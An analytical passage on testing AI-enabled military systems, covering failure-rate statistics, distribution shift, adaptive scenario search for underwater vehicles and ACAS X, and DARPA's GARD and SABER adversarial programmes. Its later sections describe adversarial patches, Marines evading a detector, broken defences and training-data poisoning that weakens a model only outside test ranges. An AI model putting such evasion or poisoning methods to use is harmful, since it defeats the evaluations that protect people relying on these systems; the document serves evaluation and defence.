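An acceptable average failure rate can hide a dangerous weakness. Wiesbrock describes a train that is allowed to miss a person on the track in at most one case in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people in one case in 10 billion and dark-skinned people in one case in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit. He concludes that the system must meet the limit for each group separately.

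The same reasoning applies to military conditions. Suppose the army wants to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 for vehicles half-hidden by a hedge at dusk, which takes 2,995 runs under that condition. If such vehicles make up two sightings in 1,000, random draws from the whole domain would need about 1.5 million runs to include that many. Wiesbrock's method fixes the light and the hedge and draws everything else from the model, so it needs only the 2,995 runs.

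This is hard to reconcile with his remark elsewhere that less frequent cases require less testing, though the remark holds if the aim is to measure the average. An earlier paper, *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024), recommends Neyman allocation, which divides the tests in proportion to each condition's frequency multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. (The printed formula omits the square root in the standard deviation.) Applied correctly to the analysts' forecast, this method gives half-hidden vehicles at dusk only about six runs in 1,000, far fewer than a commander who expects an ambush at dusk would want.

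### Hundreds of millions of miles

The best-known use of the zero-failure bound is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. Traffic crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

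This is the most favourable case, since it assumes that no deaths occur. If the cars were 20 per cent safer than people, Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing this would take about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same fleet. Less serious events are easier to study because they are more common. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take two months, could show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, and they called for simulation, scenario tests and pilot schemes.

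The same calculation applies to military systems, which offer fewer opportunities to test. To rule out a rate of one wrong attack in 10,000 sorties, an army flying 20 test sorties a day would need just over four years without a mistake or a change to the software.

Zhao and colleagues argue that testers need fewer test runs if they have good evidence from other sources, such as thorough verification of a simple safety monitor. Their method starts from a limited statement of prior confidence and assumes the worst about everything the statement leaves open. Suppose the army is already 80 per cent sure that a drone fails no more than once in 10,000 runs. By their formula, about 1,730 runs without a failure would make the army 95 per cent sure that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. If it had started only 50 per cent sure, it would need about 3,270. The saving therefore depends on the quality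 of the earlier evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, one of the paper's co-authors wrote that strong safety claims remain hard to prove even with this approach.

### When the conditions change

After the RAND report appeared, an engineer on a system-safety mailing list remarked that 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each would be enough to match the human crash rate. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Thomas (2016) added that the miles must be driven "under the same range and frequency of conditions" that human drivers face.

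Suppose a new detector misses one in ten vehicles that are half hidden at dusk, but never misses any others. If such vehicles make up one test in 10,000, the detector fails once in 100,000 tests on average and has a 97 per cent chance of passing all 2,995. If it passes, the testers correctly rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 for the mix they sampled. But if the enemy then starts hiding at dusk, and these vehicles rise to 30 per cent of sightings, the detector will miss 3 per cent of all vehicles. That is 30 times the limit, even though neither the software nor the statistics contained an error.

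Testers can calculate how much a bound on the failure rate weakens when the mix of conditions changes. The overall failure rate is the sum, over all conditions, of each condition's share multiplied by its failure rate. If no condition's share grows by more than a factor of R, and the failure rate within each condition stays the same, the overall rate cannot grow by more than a factor of R. For example, a bound of one in 1,000 becomes one in 500 if no condition's share more than doubles. In the paper's example, one condition became 3,000 times as common, so the old bound no longer ruled out any failure rate. No finite R covers a condition that was absent from the sampled mix.

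This is a strong reason to record results by condition, because testers cannot reweight a single total later. It is also a reason to test rare conditions more often than they occur, particularly those an enemy could easily make common.

### The dispute with combinatorial testing

Wiesbrock argues that combinatorial tests give invalid results for AI systems unless testers add information about frequencies. He relies on two experiments that he and Großmann reported in 2024. In the first, they tested an object detector on sets of photographs chosen to cover all pairs, triples or groups of four labels. The detector's scores on these sets did not match its score on a random sample.

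In the second experiment, the researchers used a network that classifies pictures of pedestrians. Its developer had reported an accuracy of about 95.5 per cent. A test set in which all combinations of labels were equally common gave a clearly different figure. Sets that followed the frequency of each label gave results much closer to the developer's, even when the researchers had estimated the frequencies from public statistics and their own experience. Adding estimated dependencies between the labels brought the result closer still.

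These results support using rough frequencies rather than none, but their scope is narrow. The researchers took their test pictures from the network's training data and treated the developer's score as correct. They showed only that a test set with a similar mix of scenarios reproduces that score. If the developer's data had too few pedestrians in the rain, a test set that copied its mix would too.

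Advocates of combinatorial testing are mostly concerned with a different goal, finding faults. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) recommends the method because it can explore a very large input space systematically with relatively few tests, provided that testers choose the right parameters and values. Random sampling can be very inefficient at finding faults. Suppose a detector always fails when two particular conditions coincide, which happens once in 10,000 sightings. A random set of 500 scenarios has only a 5 per cent chance of including the pair, whereas a covering array includes it by design.

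The same array cannot be used to estimate a failure rate. If three of its 30 runs fail, the rate in use might be far below or far above 10 per cent, depending on how common those three situations are. Reweighting the runs by how often each situation occurs is of limited help, because a few dozen runs leave nearly all the full combinations of conditions untested. Testers would have to merge the combinations into broad groups, and the failure rate may vary widely within a group.

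When a detector fails, engineers can collect more training images of that situation, so individual failures are more useful than Wiesbrock suggests when he says that engineers cannot fix them. In the earlier coverage experiments, images chosen to fill gaps improved a model more than images chosen at random. He is right, however, that a combinatorial score is not a reliability figure. A sensible order would be to search for faults with a covering array, retrain the detector, freeze the version, and then estimate its failure rate on a fresh random sample. Failures from the first stage should not count towards the estimate, since testers went looking for them.

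### Frequencies for a war not yet fought

The idea of testing software according to its expected use is decades old. *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) traces it to the software engineer John Musa, whose "operational profile" lists the ways a program runs and the probability of each. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) states that the exact profile is hard or impossible to know before release, and that a test plan suited to one profile may do badly under another. In its small example with two software modules, a plan that assumed a share of 50 per cent lost 0.1 per cent of the achievable reliability when the true share was 52 per cent and 3.4 per cent when it was 62, so the loss grew much faster than the error in the share.

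A military tester can find out how often some conditions occur. Climate records and maps cover weather, daylight and terrain. Armies also write mission profiles, which describe how they expect to use their equipment. *Methodology of Developing A Combined Environmental Stress Schedule for Reliability Growth Testing* (2006) explains how to turn such a profile into a schedule of climate and vibration tests for equipment on a tracked vehicle. It draws on research in the Arizona desert and the Alaskan arctic. Exercises can show how often a unit's own crews fly at dusk or lose their radio link.

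The enemy's behaviour is much harder to estimate, and past wars may be a misleading guide. Patriot crews in 2003 had prepared for large numbers of missiles but instead encountered large numbers of friendly aircraft. Analysts could give a range for each uncertain frequency rather than a single value, and testers could calculate the score across that range. Wiesbrock also suggests using the domain model as a requirements document, in which the customer states what the system will encounter and how often. This may be the model's most practical benefit for an army, because an intelligence officer can challenge a written figure more easily than an assumption implicit in a test set.

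Testers can also calculate how far the mix of conditions would have to change before the system failed its requirement. The patrol drone would fall below its 90 per cent requirement if half-hidden vehicles at dusk made up more than about 11 per cent of sightings and the other three conditions kept their relative proportions. Analysts may be unable to say whether the true share will be 2 or 5 per cent, but still be able to judge whether 11 per cent is plausible. If the enemy can produce that share simply by delaying convoys until sunset, the drone needs improvement even if the forecast share is lower.

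Once a war begins, the army can count how often its drones meet each condition and revise the frequencies. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a way to update the estimated risk too. After t tests of a condition without a failure, the estimated chance of failure there is 1 ÷ (t + 2), and the condition adds that chance multiplied by its share of use to the overall risk. Suppose an improved detector has passed 98 tests with half-hidden vehicles at dusk, which makes its estimated chance of failure there 1 per cent. If the condition's share is 0.2 per cent, it adds 0.002 per cent to the overall risk. If the share rises to 30 per cent, it adds 0.3 per cent, and getting back to 0.002 per cent would take about 14,900 more tests without a failure. An army at war is unlikely to have time for that many, but it can reduce the condition's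 share by keeping the drones away from hedgerows at dusk.

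## Searching for failures in simulated missions of unmanned vehicles

Random sampling is slow to find rare faults, and testers can infer little from a single failure about the range of dangerous conditions. Testers who mainly want to find weaknesses can instead have an algorithm choose each new scenario based on earlier results.

The US Navy has used this approach for unmanned underwater vehicles. Engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool with funding from the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018), a University of Maryland dissertation by one of the tool's lead developers, describes how it works and how it performed in the water. The vehicle's software consisted of hand-written behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and returning home, and rules for which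 behaviour took priority. The tool evaluates only what the vehicle does, so testers could apply it to a learned component in the same way.

### Finding where behaviour changes

The tool looks for performance boundaries, where a small change in the scenario causes a large change in the outcome. In one simulated mission, a slight shift in an obstacle's position closes a narrow channel. On one side of the boundary, the vehicle hits the obstacle. On the other, it avoids the obstacle, calculates that the detour would use too much fuel, and turns back.

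An engineer first lists the parameters that may vary, such as the positions of obstacles, and defines how to score a mission. The underwater vehicle passes or fails separately on its tasks and on safety, so each run falls into one of four groups: both, tasks only, safety only, or neither. After a first batch of runs, the software generates many candidate scenarios at random and estimates how informative each would be. It runs the best ones, adds their results to the data and repeats.

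The estimate comes from a cheap statistical model. For each candidate, the software finds the most similar scenarios it has already run and calculates

value = V<sup>g</sup> × D<sup>v</sup>

where V measures how much the outcomes of those neighbours differ, D is their average distance from the candidate, and g and v set the balance between the two. When outcomes fall into groups, V is the share of pairs of neighbours that belong to different groups. Here are three candidates with five neighbours each and both exponents set to 1 (the figures are invented):

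| Outcomes of the five neighbours | V | D | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 successes, 2 failures | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 4 successes, 1 failure | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| 5 successes | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The software would run the second candidate first, because its neighbours had different outcomes and few runs have tested that area. The third candidate shows a weakness of the formula. Its neighbours are the furthest away, but its value is zero because they all succeeded, so the search could easily miss a small pocket of failures among them. Starting with an even spread of runs reduces this risk.

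Mullins also tried a more elaborate model, a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth surface to the results and estimates the uncertainty of that fit. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs, so twice as many runs take eight times as long to process, and he did not use it for the largest searches.

Irrelevant parameters were a bigger problem. If an obstacle's position has no effect on the outcome, two runs that are practically identical can look far apart. With as many as ten useless parameters added to an artificial test problem, the share of runs that landed near a boundary fell by about 90 per cent. The loss shrank to about 15 per cent when the software estimated each parameter's influence and reduced the scale of those that mattered little.

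After the runs, the software pairs each scenario with its nearest neighbour in a different group, so that an engineer can look for the small difference that changed the outcome. In one pair, the vehicle had to surface and transmit data within a time window. With the longer window, it spent fuel trying to get round a barrier and failed to complete its tasks. With the shorter one, it left for the transmission area earlier and saved enough fuel to complete them, but then got trapped between obstacles and crossed a forbidden area to reach home. Few engineers would have thought to test whether a shorter window helps the vehicle finish its tasks but makes it less safe.

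### A million simulated missions

For the main comparison, Mullins varied 18 parameters, including the start time (which determined the tide), the transmission window, and the positions of five obstacles and a forbidden area. He submitted a million runs chosen by the search and a million spread evenly by a Sobol design, a standard method. The Sobol design is a tougher baseline than random sampling, which leaves clumps and gaps. After he removed invalid runs, such as those with an obstacle on top of the recovery point, 883,000 of the search's runs and 850,000 of the Sobol runs remained.

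A million runs are few for a problem of this size, since trying just three values of each of the 18 parameters in every combination would take 3<sup>18</sup> runs, or about 387 million. The search made modestly better use of its runs. The number of samples on the most common type of boundary fell by 20 per cent, while the number on each of the five rarer types rose by at least half. The paired scenarios were also 4 to 8 per cent closer together, which makes it slightly easier to see what caused the change.

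Nobody knew where the true boundaries lay, so the experiment could not show how many either method had missed. In an artificial problem with three parameters and known boundaries, 12 per cent of the search's first 3,000 runs fell close to a boundary, compared with 3.5 per cent for the even spread. The vehicle's software was also deliberately mediocre, so that all four outcomes would occur often. A better vehicle would have smaller regions of failure, which would be harder to find with any search.

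Random variation between runs also makes the search harder. A vehicle under water cannot receive satellite navigation signals, so its position estimate drifts. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes one scenario that ended in full success on the first run, a failed task on the second and a safety violation on the third. As the drift increased, the boundaries between outcomes widened until the software labelled the entire test space a boundary. On an artificial problem with enough noise, the search did no better than spreading the tests evenly.

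To address this, they grouped runs by continuous measurements, such as the distance from a waypoint, instead of by pass or fail. A vehicle that makes the same decision and takes the same route twice might touch a forbidden area on one run and clear it by a metre on the next, which changes its score. The new groups stayed stable even when drift made the vehicle miss its target consistently. This lets engineers separate poor navigation from poor decisions, but a commander still needs to know how often the vehicle enters the forbidden area.

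### Five predictions tested in the water

In November 2017 the team took the results to the Navy's test range at Keyport, Washington. The vehicle was an Iver2, a torpedo-shaped craft about 1.5 metres long. The team had reduced the mission to 13 parameters and generated 150,000 scenarios, 30,000 spread widely and 120,000 from the search. About 123,000 ran successfully. The team had time for only 24 trials at the range, so they chose five pairs of scenarios and planned to run each scenario twice, keeping the remaining trials in reserve.

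Before the trials, the engineers simulated about 2,000 slight variations of each chosen scenario. Most turned out to be much closer to a change in behaviour than the first data had suggested, and some were close to changes the search had missed. For two of the pairs, the team prepared versions that were further apart, in case the originals fell on the same side of the behaviour boundary during the water trials.

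| Behaviour tested | Result in the water |
|---|---|
| Entering a forbidden area close to a waypoint | Matched the simulation |
| Giving up a waypoint close to a forbidden area | Matched, but the rest of the route differed |
| Leaving early to transmit | Appeared after the team adjusted the scenarios |
| Going back to finish tasks after transmitting | Appeared after adjustment, but the vehicle turned home earlier than predicted |
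| Transmitting before doing the other tasks | Matched in the only pair of runs the weather allowed |

The simulator's tidal data had almost no relationship to the currents at the range, and the vehicle's speed also differed from the simulation. Mullins reports that, as a result, the vehicle behaved as if it had started with more battery power and later time windows. He counts the demonstration as a success because all five behaviours appeared. Their appearance is good evidence that the search had found real features of the software, but weaker evidence of where the boundaries lay, because two of the five pairs needed adjustment.

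The vehicle had no sonar for detecting obstacles, so the team used imaginary forbidden areas in place of obstacles and gave the software simulated sonar readings. The trials therefore tested the vehicle's decisions, movement and battery use, but not its ability to detect obstacles. None of the 24 trials used scenarios chosen by experienced testers or taken from the even spread, so they could not show whether the search had made better use of the trials than either alternative would have.

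### The most probable route to a collision

Adaptive stress testing gives priority to the most likely failures, whereas boundary search largely ignores how likely a combination of events is. Researchers used adaptive stress testing on ACAS X, which warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large airliners carry. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018.

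The failure is a near mid-air collision, which *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines as two aircraft passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. The simulator contains models of the aircraft, their sensors and their pilots. At every step chance plays a part, for example in how quickly a pilot reacts. The search looks for the sequence of steps that ends in a near collision and has the highest probability:

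maximise P(step 1) × P(step 2) × … × P(step n)

Multiplying many small probabilities produces numbers too small for a computer to handle accurately, so the software adds their logarithms instead, which doesn't change the ranking. A run without a near collision receives an infinite penalty, so it always scores below a run with one.

Suppose two sequences of events, with invented probabilities, lead to a near collision. In the first, one pilot reacts extremely late, which happens once in 1,000 encounters. In the second, a pilot reacts slightly late, the other aircraft turns and a sensor reading is poor. These three events are independent and each has a probability of one in 20, so the second sequence has a probability of one in 8,000. The natural logarithms of the event probabilities add up to −6.9 for the first sequence and −9.0 for the second, so the search ranks the first higher, even though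 each event in the second is more likely.

The search chooses the seeds, the starting numbers from which the simulator generates random events such as the pilot's reaction and the sensor error, and uses reinforcement learning to discover which choices tend to lead towards a failure. Because it controls only the seeds, it doesn't need access to the inner workings of either ACAS X or the simulator. Engineers can replay any failure exactly by entering the same seeds.

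*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that the method found near mid-air collisions involving a prototype of ACAS X. It also reports that, across several sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X had a significantly lower risk of near collision than TCAS and better alert rates. A system can be safer on average and still have failures that a search can find. A variant of the method runs two systems through the same encounter and looks for cases where only one of them fails. An army could use this variant to check whether a software update had introduced a fault.

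The most probable single sequence may not belong to the most common kind of failure. In the example, the late reaction has a probability of one in 1,000. If three smaller problems could combine in 100 different ways, each with a probability of one in 8,000, those combinations together would be about 12 times as likely as the late reaction. Engineers who fixed only the late reaction would leave most of the risk in place.

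The developers of the airliner version, ACAS Xa, also tested it outside simulation. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), they conducted two major series of flight tests with scripted encounters, followed by nine months of operational evaluation across the United States.

### Language models that write scenarios

The searches above adjust numbers that an engineer chose in advance. A language model can instead work from a written description of the vehicle and its surroundings, and propose arrangements such as a wall of obstacles across the shortest route. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) tested this idea on a simulated robot that had learned by trial and reward to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles.

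One language model wrote the scenarios, and a second, from a different developer, criticised them. The first model then revised the scenarios, and a simulator ran each one 50 times. If the robot succeeded in at most 45 of those runs, hit obstacles more than 24 times in total or reached less than three quarters of the tiles on average, the first model wrote similar scenarios. Otherwise, it received descriptions of recent scenarios and instructions to try something new. Everything ran on one laptop, which would suit a military tester who cannot send secret data to an outside company.

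Hodge and colleagues compared 512 of these scenarios with two random sets of the same size, using 25,600 runs per method. The robot failed more often and had more collisions in the language model's scenarios. The written descriptions of those scenarios also helped to explain why, because they made patterns easier to spot than a table of coordinates would have. Two of the three worst scenarios had dense clusters of obstacles near the robot's starting point, and in one of those it collided 89 times in 50 runs.

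However, the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from where the language model placed the obstacles and tiles. The model usually chose the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random sets varied both numbers, and more obstacles and tiles generally make the task harder. A fairer test would have given the random method the same numbers. Some of the model's scenarios also had more than the permitted ten obstacles, so any failures in them occurred outside the robot's declared operating domain. The model also favoured a few patterns and covered less of the arena than random placement did. Hodge and colleagues recommend using both methods together, and their results support this recommendation.

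For drones, much of this work is still at the design stage. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) proposes using a language model to write a mission, convert it into instructions for a particular simulator, analyse the flight record and suggest the next test. In its example, a search-and-rescue drone loses sight of a missing person near dense foliage while the wind gusts and satellite navigation weakens. The language model would then vary the gusts, the person's path and the moment when navigation fails, to find out which contributed to the failure. In early interviews, practitioners suggested that automating this work could reduce testing effort by 50 to 80 per cent, but the paper presents no experiment. Agrawal and colleagues warn that a language model may give a convincing but false explanation for a failure, so they want it to cite specific moments in the flight record that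 an engineer can check.

*Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, describes OpenSBT, a free tool that searches for driving scenarios in which a car's software fails. Researchers have demonstrated it on automatic emergency braking in two simulators, with the car-parts maker Denso as a partner. The white paper suggests using the same method to find failures in a drone's navigation or target recognition caused by jamming or false satellite signals.

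Sofia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the tool under such conditions. Its search procedure should transfer fairly easily, since it needs only adjustable parameters and a score. The simulator will probably take more work, because a model built for braking distances contains no jammers, and somebody has to work out how the drone's receiver responds to jamming. A human opponent can also invent tactics that a search over jamming settings doesn't cover.

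### Why a list of failures is not a failure rate

In the data for the Keyport trials, 57 per cent of scenarios ended in a safety failure. The vehicle would not necessarily fail at that rate on real missions, because the engineers chose the range of each parameter and the search deliberately selected four fifths of the scenarios.

A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. The rule that about 3,000 passes exclude a failure rate of one in 1,000 applies only to independent random missions, but a search chooses each mission using earlier results. If its first random missions all miss a small fault, later ones may concentrate on boundaries elsewhere. Testers can check a search by planting faults of known size in the software and counting how many the search finds, although real faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

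Errors in the simulator also distort the search results. If the simulated sonar sometimes fails to register a thin barrier, a good search will return hundreds of collisions that the real vehicle would have avoided. If the simulated sonar works better than the real one, the search will miss real failures. Engineers can repeat the failures in a second simulator built by other people and look first at those that occur in both. Mullins notes that this would double the work of connecting the vehicle's software to a simulator, and the two simulators may still share a mistaken assumption.

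#### Correcting for the choice of hard cases

Statisticians have a partial answer to the problem of failure rates, called importance sampling. Testers deliberately run too many dangerous scenarios, then give each result a weight that corrects for it. If p(x) is the probability of scenario x in real use and q(x) is the probability with which the testers draw it, the weight is

w(x) = p(x) ÷ q(x)

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of all failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

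Suppose an underwater vehicle meets a strong current on one mission in 1,000. It hits a barrier on 20 per cent of those missions and never on the others, so its true failure rate is one in 5,000. (These figures are invented.) Testers with a budget of 10,000 simulated missions could draw them in either of two ways:

| | Ordinary random sampling | Half the runs with a strong current |
|---|---|---|
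| Runs with a strong current | 10 | 5,000 |
| Expected failures | 2 | 1,000 |
| Weight of each failure | 1 | 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002 |
| Estimated failure rate | 2 ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 5,000 | (1,000 × 0.002) ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 5,000 |
| Typical error of the estimate | 71% | 3% |

Both methods give the right answer on average, but ordinary sampling would need about 5.6 million runs to be as precise as the weighted method. The weighted method needs so many fewer runs because the testers knew that strong currents were dangerous, and a search can provide this kind of knowledge.

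If the testers are wrong about where the danger lies, the method can produce a badly misleading estimate. Suppose they put 9,990 of the 10,000 runs in strong currents and only ten in calmer water, where 99.9 per cent of real missions take place. Each calm run then has a weight of 999, so one failure among the ten would raise the estimated failure rate by about ten percentage points. If none of the ten failed, the estimate would look reassuringly precise, although ten runs are almost no evidence about ordinary missions. Testers should therefore keep a substantial share of runs for conditions they believe to be safe.

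Testers usually cannot use runs from the search itself in this calculation. The planning tool picks the highest-scoring candidates after each batch, so no simple formula gives the probability q(x) that it chose a particular scenario. Testers can instead use the search to learn which conditions are dangerous, then set a fixed sampling plan that favours those conditions and draw new runs from it.

They still need the real frequencies, p(x), which even good records may not provide. At Keyport, the tidal data were wrong even though the engineers had built them from the records of nearby oceanographic stations.

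## Opponents who adapt: DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how eight US Marines approached a sensor designed to detect people and all went undetected. The sensor came from Squad X, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the Pentagon. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, the Marines first spent six days walking around in front of the sensor to provide training data. On the seventh day, they tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a fir tree in front of him.

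The story is second-hand, since Scharre heard it from Phil Root, a DARPA official. WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) retells it with 300 yards instead of metres. The trial was also small. Even if the eight attempts had been independent, eight misses in a row would be compatible with a detection rate as high as 31 per cent. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved since.

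It still illustrates how an opponent can defeat a fixed set of scenarios. Images from the first six days, held back from training, would have made a representative test set for walking Marines, and the detector might well have scored highly on it. The Marines got past the detector by doing things nobody had recorded. An automated search for scenarios would not have included a cardboard box either, unless an engineer had thought to list one.

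Opponents can also adapt once a system is in service, trying one disguise after another and teaching every unit the one that works. Reweighting old test results can't account for a disguise that nobody tested, which is one reason the Pentagon's rule on adaptive adversaries is hard to satisfy.

### Average, worst case and free play

Suppose testers have images of 100 vehicles and three manipulations, A, B and C, that change how a vehicle looks to the camera. They apply each manipulation to every vehicle and run the recogniser again. (The figures are invented.)

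| What the opponent does | Vehicles found, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 96 |
| Uses A on every vehicle | 84 |
| Uses B on every vehicle | 80 |
| Uses C on every vehicle | 76 |
| Uses whatever works best on each vehicle | 48 |

If one vehicle in 50 carries a manipulation, and the three types are equally common, the average score is

0.98 × 96% + 0.02 × 80% = 95.7%

The worst-case score within this set is 48 per cent, the share of vehicles that the recogniser finds under all four conditions. It is lower than the score for any single manipulation because A, B and C hide different vehicles.

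To limit the recogniser to 48 vehicles, the opponent must know which manipulation works on each one. That requires access to the model, a good copy of it or a lot of trial and error. An opponent who had to choose one manipulation for every vehicle would choose C, and the recogniser would still find 76. A worst-case score therefore means little unless testers also report how much they assumed the opponent knew.

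The score also covers only the manipulations on the list. A team free to improvise might find a fourth that cuts the result to 20, as the Marines did in effect with their box. Finding one would prove that the weakness exists, but a failed attempt would be harder to interpret, because a more skilled team, or the same team with another month, might have succeeded.

### GARD: testing defences against deception

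DARPA announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme in February 2019. According to DARPA (2019), defences at the time protected AI models against specific attacks that their designers had defined in advance. According to its web page (DARPA, *GARD*), the programme aims to develop defences that work against broad categories of attack, a theory of why models are vulnerable, and a testbed that evaluates defences in realistic scenarios.

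The testbed, Armory, runs a defence against known attacks and lets researchers alter the scenario to see whether the result holds. Researchers from IBM, Google, the University of Chicago, the non-profit MITRE and the company Two Six Technologies built Armory and its companion tools, which DARPA released to the public in December 2021 (DARPA, 2021). Bruce Draper, who then managed GARD, compared this openness to that of cryptography, where methods improve because outsiders can try to break them.

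The release also included "test dummies", defences with known faults on which researchers could practise evaluation. DARPA reported that developers often believed a defence would stop many kinds of attack, then found that a minor variation got past it. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) describes tests against attackers who do not adapt to the defence as being of very limited use.

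Later research showed how much a weak test can mislead. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to check whether an attack is strong enough to serve as a test, and applies it to 13 published defences that researchers had since broken. The check would have flagged the original evaluation as insufficient for 11 of them. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) describes an attack designed for AI-Guardian, a defence that a leading security conference had accepted. The attack reduced the protected model's accuracy to zero.

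In the example above, the manipulations hide 48 vehicles that the recogniser would otherwise find. Testers with a weak search might discover manipulations that hide only 24 of them, and would then report a worst case of 72 per cent instead of 48. A measured worst case is therefore an upper limit on the true one, and a poor search makes the recogniser look better than it is.

GARD has ended. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for it in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025. DARPA passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which can adapt them for military use. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, called GARD's defences state of the art, but gave no figures for their performance on a military system.

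### Do manipulations work outside the laboratory?

GARD's most useful published numbers on this question come from a set of photographs. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, tested 60 printed patterns designed to make a detector report an object that isn't there. Twenty volunteers photographed the patterns in public places with their phones, from different distances and angles and in different light, which produced 1,011 images. The researchers also inserted the patterns digitally into other photographs for comparison. These are the results for one of the three detectors:

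| Effect on the detector | Inserted digitally | Printed and photographed |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the object the designers had chosen (patterns made for this detector) | 50% | 17% |
| Reported any false object (patterns made for this detector) | 89% | 43% |
| Reported any false object (all patterns) | 77% | 38% |

The chosen false object appeared in 50 per cent of digital tests but only 17 per cent of photographs of the printed patterns. Much of this fall seems to be due to size, because the photographed patterns typically filled about 2 per cent of the image and the digital ones between 5 and 25 per cent. Among patterns made for this detector that filled less than a tenth of the image, the chosen false object appeared in 7 per cent of digital tests and 15 per cent of photographs. Size does not explain why false objects of any kind also appeared less often in photographs, since for these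 small patterns the rate still fell from 80 to 41 per cent.

In the 11 photographs where one of these patterns filled a tenth of the image or more, the detector reported the chosen object every time. Eleven photographs are too few to establish a rate, but a pattern would also fill more of the image as a drone flew towards it. The detector reported the chosen object less often as the viewing angle increased, in 21 per cent of head-on photographs, 16 per cent of those taken at a moderate angle and none of the nine taken at a severe angle.

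The attacker's knowledge of the detector also mattered. When the researchers ran the photographs through a detector other than the one a pattern was made for, it reported the attacker's chosen object in 0 to 14 per cent of them, depending on the pair of detectors. The figures for any false object are less informative, because the detectors often labelled square patterns as kites. An ordinary colourful card might have had some of the same effect, but the collection has no such cards for comparison.

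Braunegg and colleagues also trained a detector on artificial images to find the patterns themselves, and it found about 98 per cent of them. A version trained on patches of random noise also found about 98 per cent, which suggests that both detectors were mainly reacting to bright colours and busy textures. The researchers warn that an attacker could probably evade such a defence with patterns that look more like natural scenes. A test on the same photographs could not reveal this weakness, because the patterns in them never change.

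DARPA's later programme, SABER, starts from the view that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", according to its web page. Laboratory researchers often control the exact image that reaches the model and know the model's internal values, whereas an attacker in the field has to deal with glare, weather, distance and moving cameras. Braunegg and colleagues cite earlier work in which manipulations typically failed outdoors unless their designers had allowed for changes in angle and light. But they conclude from their own photographs that an attacker could develop a pattern on a computer with some confidence that it would work in the real world.

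The photographs support a position between the two. Some manipulations survive ordinary changes in light, distance and angle often enough that testers should include them, though much less often than digital tests suggest. The percentages do not carry over to a military recogniser, because the tests used still photographs of patterns aimed at 2019 detectors, and the patterns added false objects such as bottles and suitcases instead of hiding real vehicles.

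Video could also change the result in either direction. Suppose a drone reports a target only if three successive images agree, and a pattern fools the detector in 17 per cent of images. If the errors were independent from image to image, the pattern would produce a false report 0.5 per cent of the time. If the three images were almost identical, the figure would be close to 17 per cent. Testers would have to fly the drone past the pattern to find out which figure is closer to the actual rate.

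### SABER: attack teams in the field

DARPA opened SABER to proposals in March 2025 with *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). The programme aims to build a model "red team", a group that plays the enemy, and to measure how much damage this team can do to AI-enabled vehicles in realistic conditions. The call for proposals treats laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks achieve and describes their effect in practice as an open question. That bound is reasonable for any one manipulation, but it does not limit what inventive opponents can do, such as the Marines, who needed no laboratory technique.

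The plan has two exercises of nine months each. In the first, the team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a goal. In the second, it tries to make small drones fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. Each exercise has four events lasting at least a week, in months one, three, six and nine. The team receives no passwords or model files in advance and may have to gain access by itself.

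It may attack any part of the chain that feeds the AI, including the surroundings, the sensors and the data used for retraining. The call for proposals gives the example of corrupted training data that weakens a model in one environment but leaves it performing well on test ranges. Test-range scenarios would not reveal that fault, however carefully testers had matched them to real missions.

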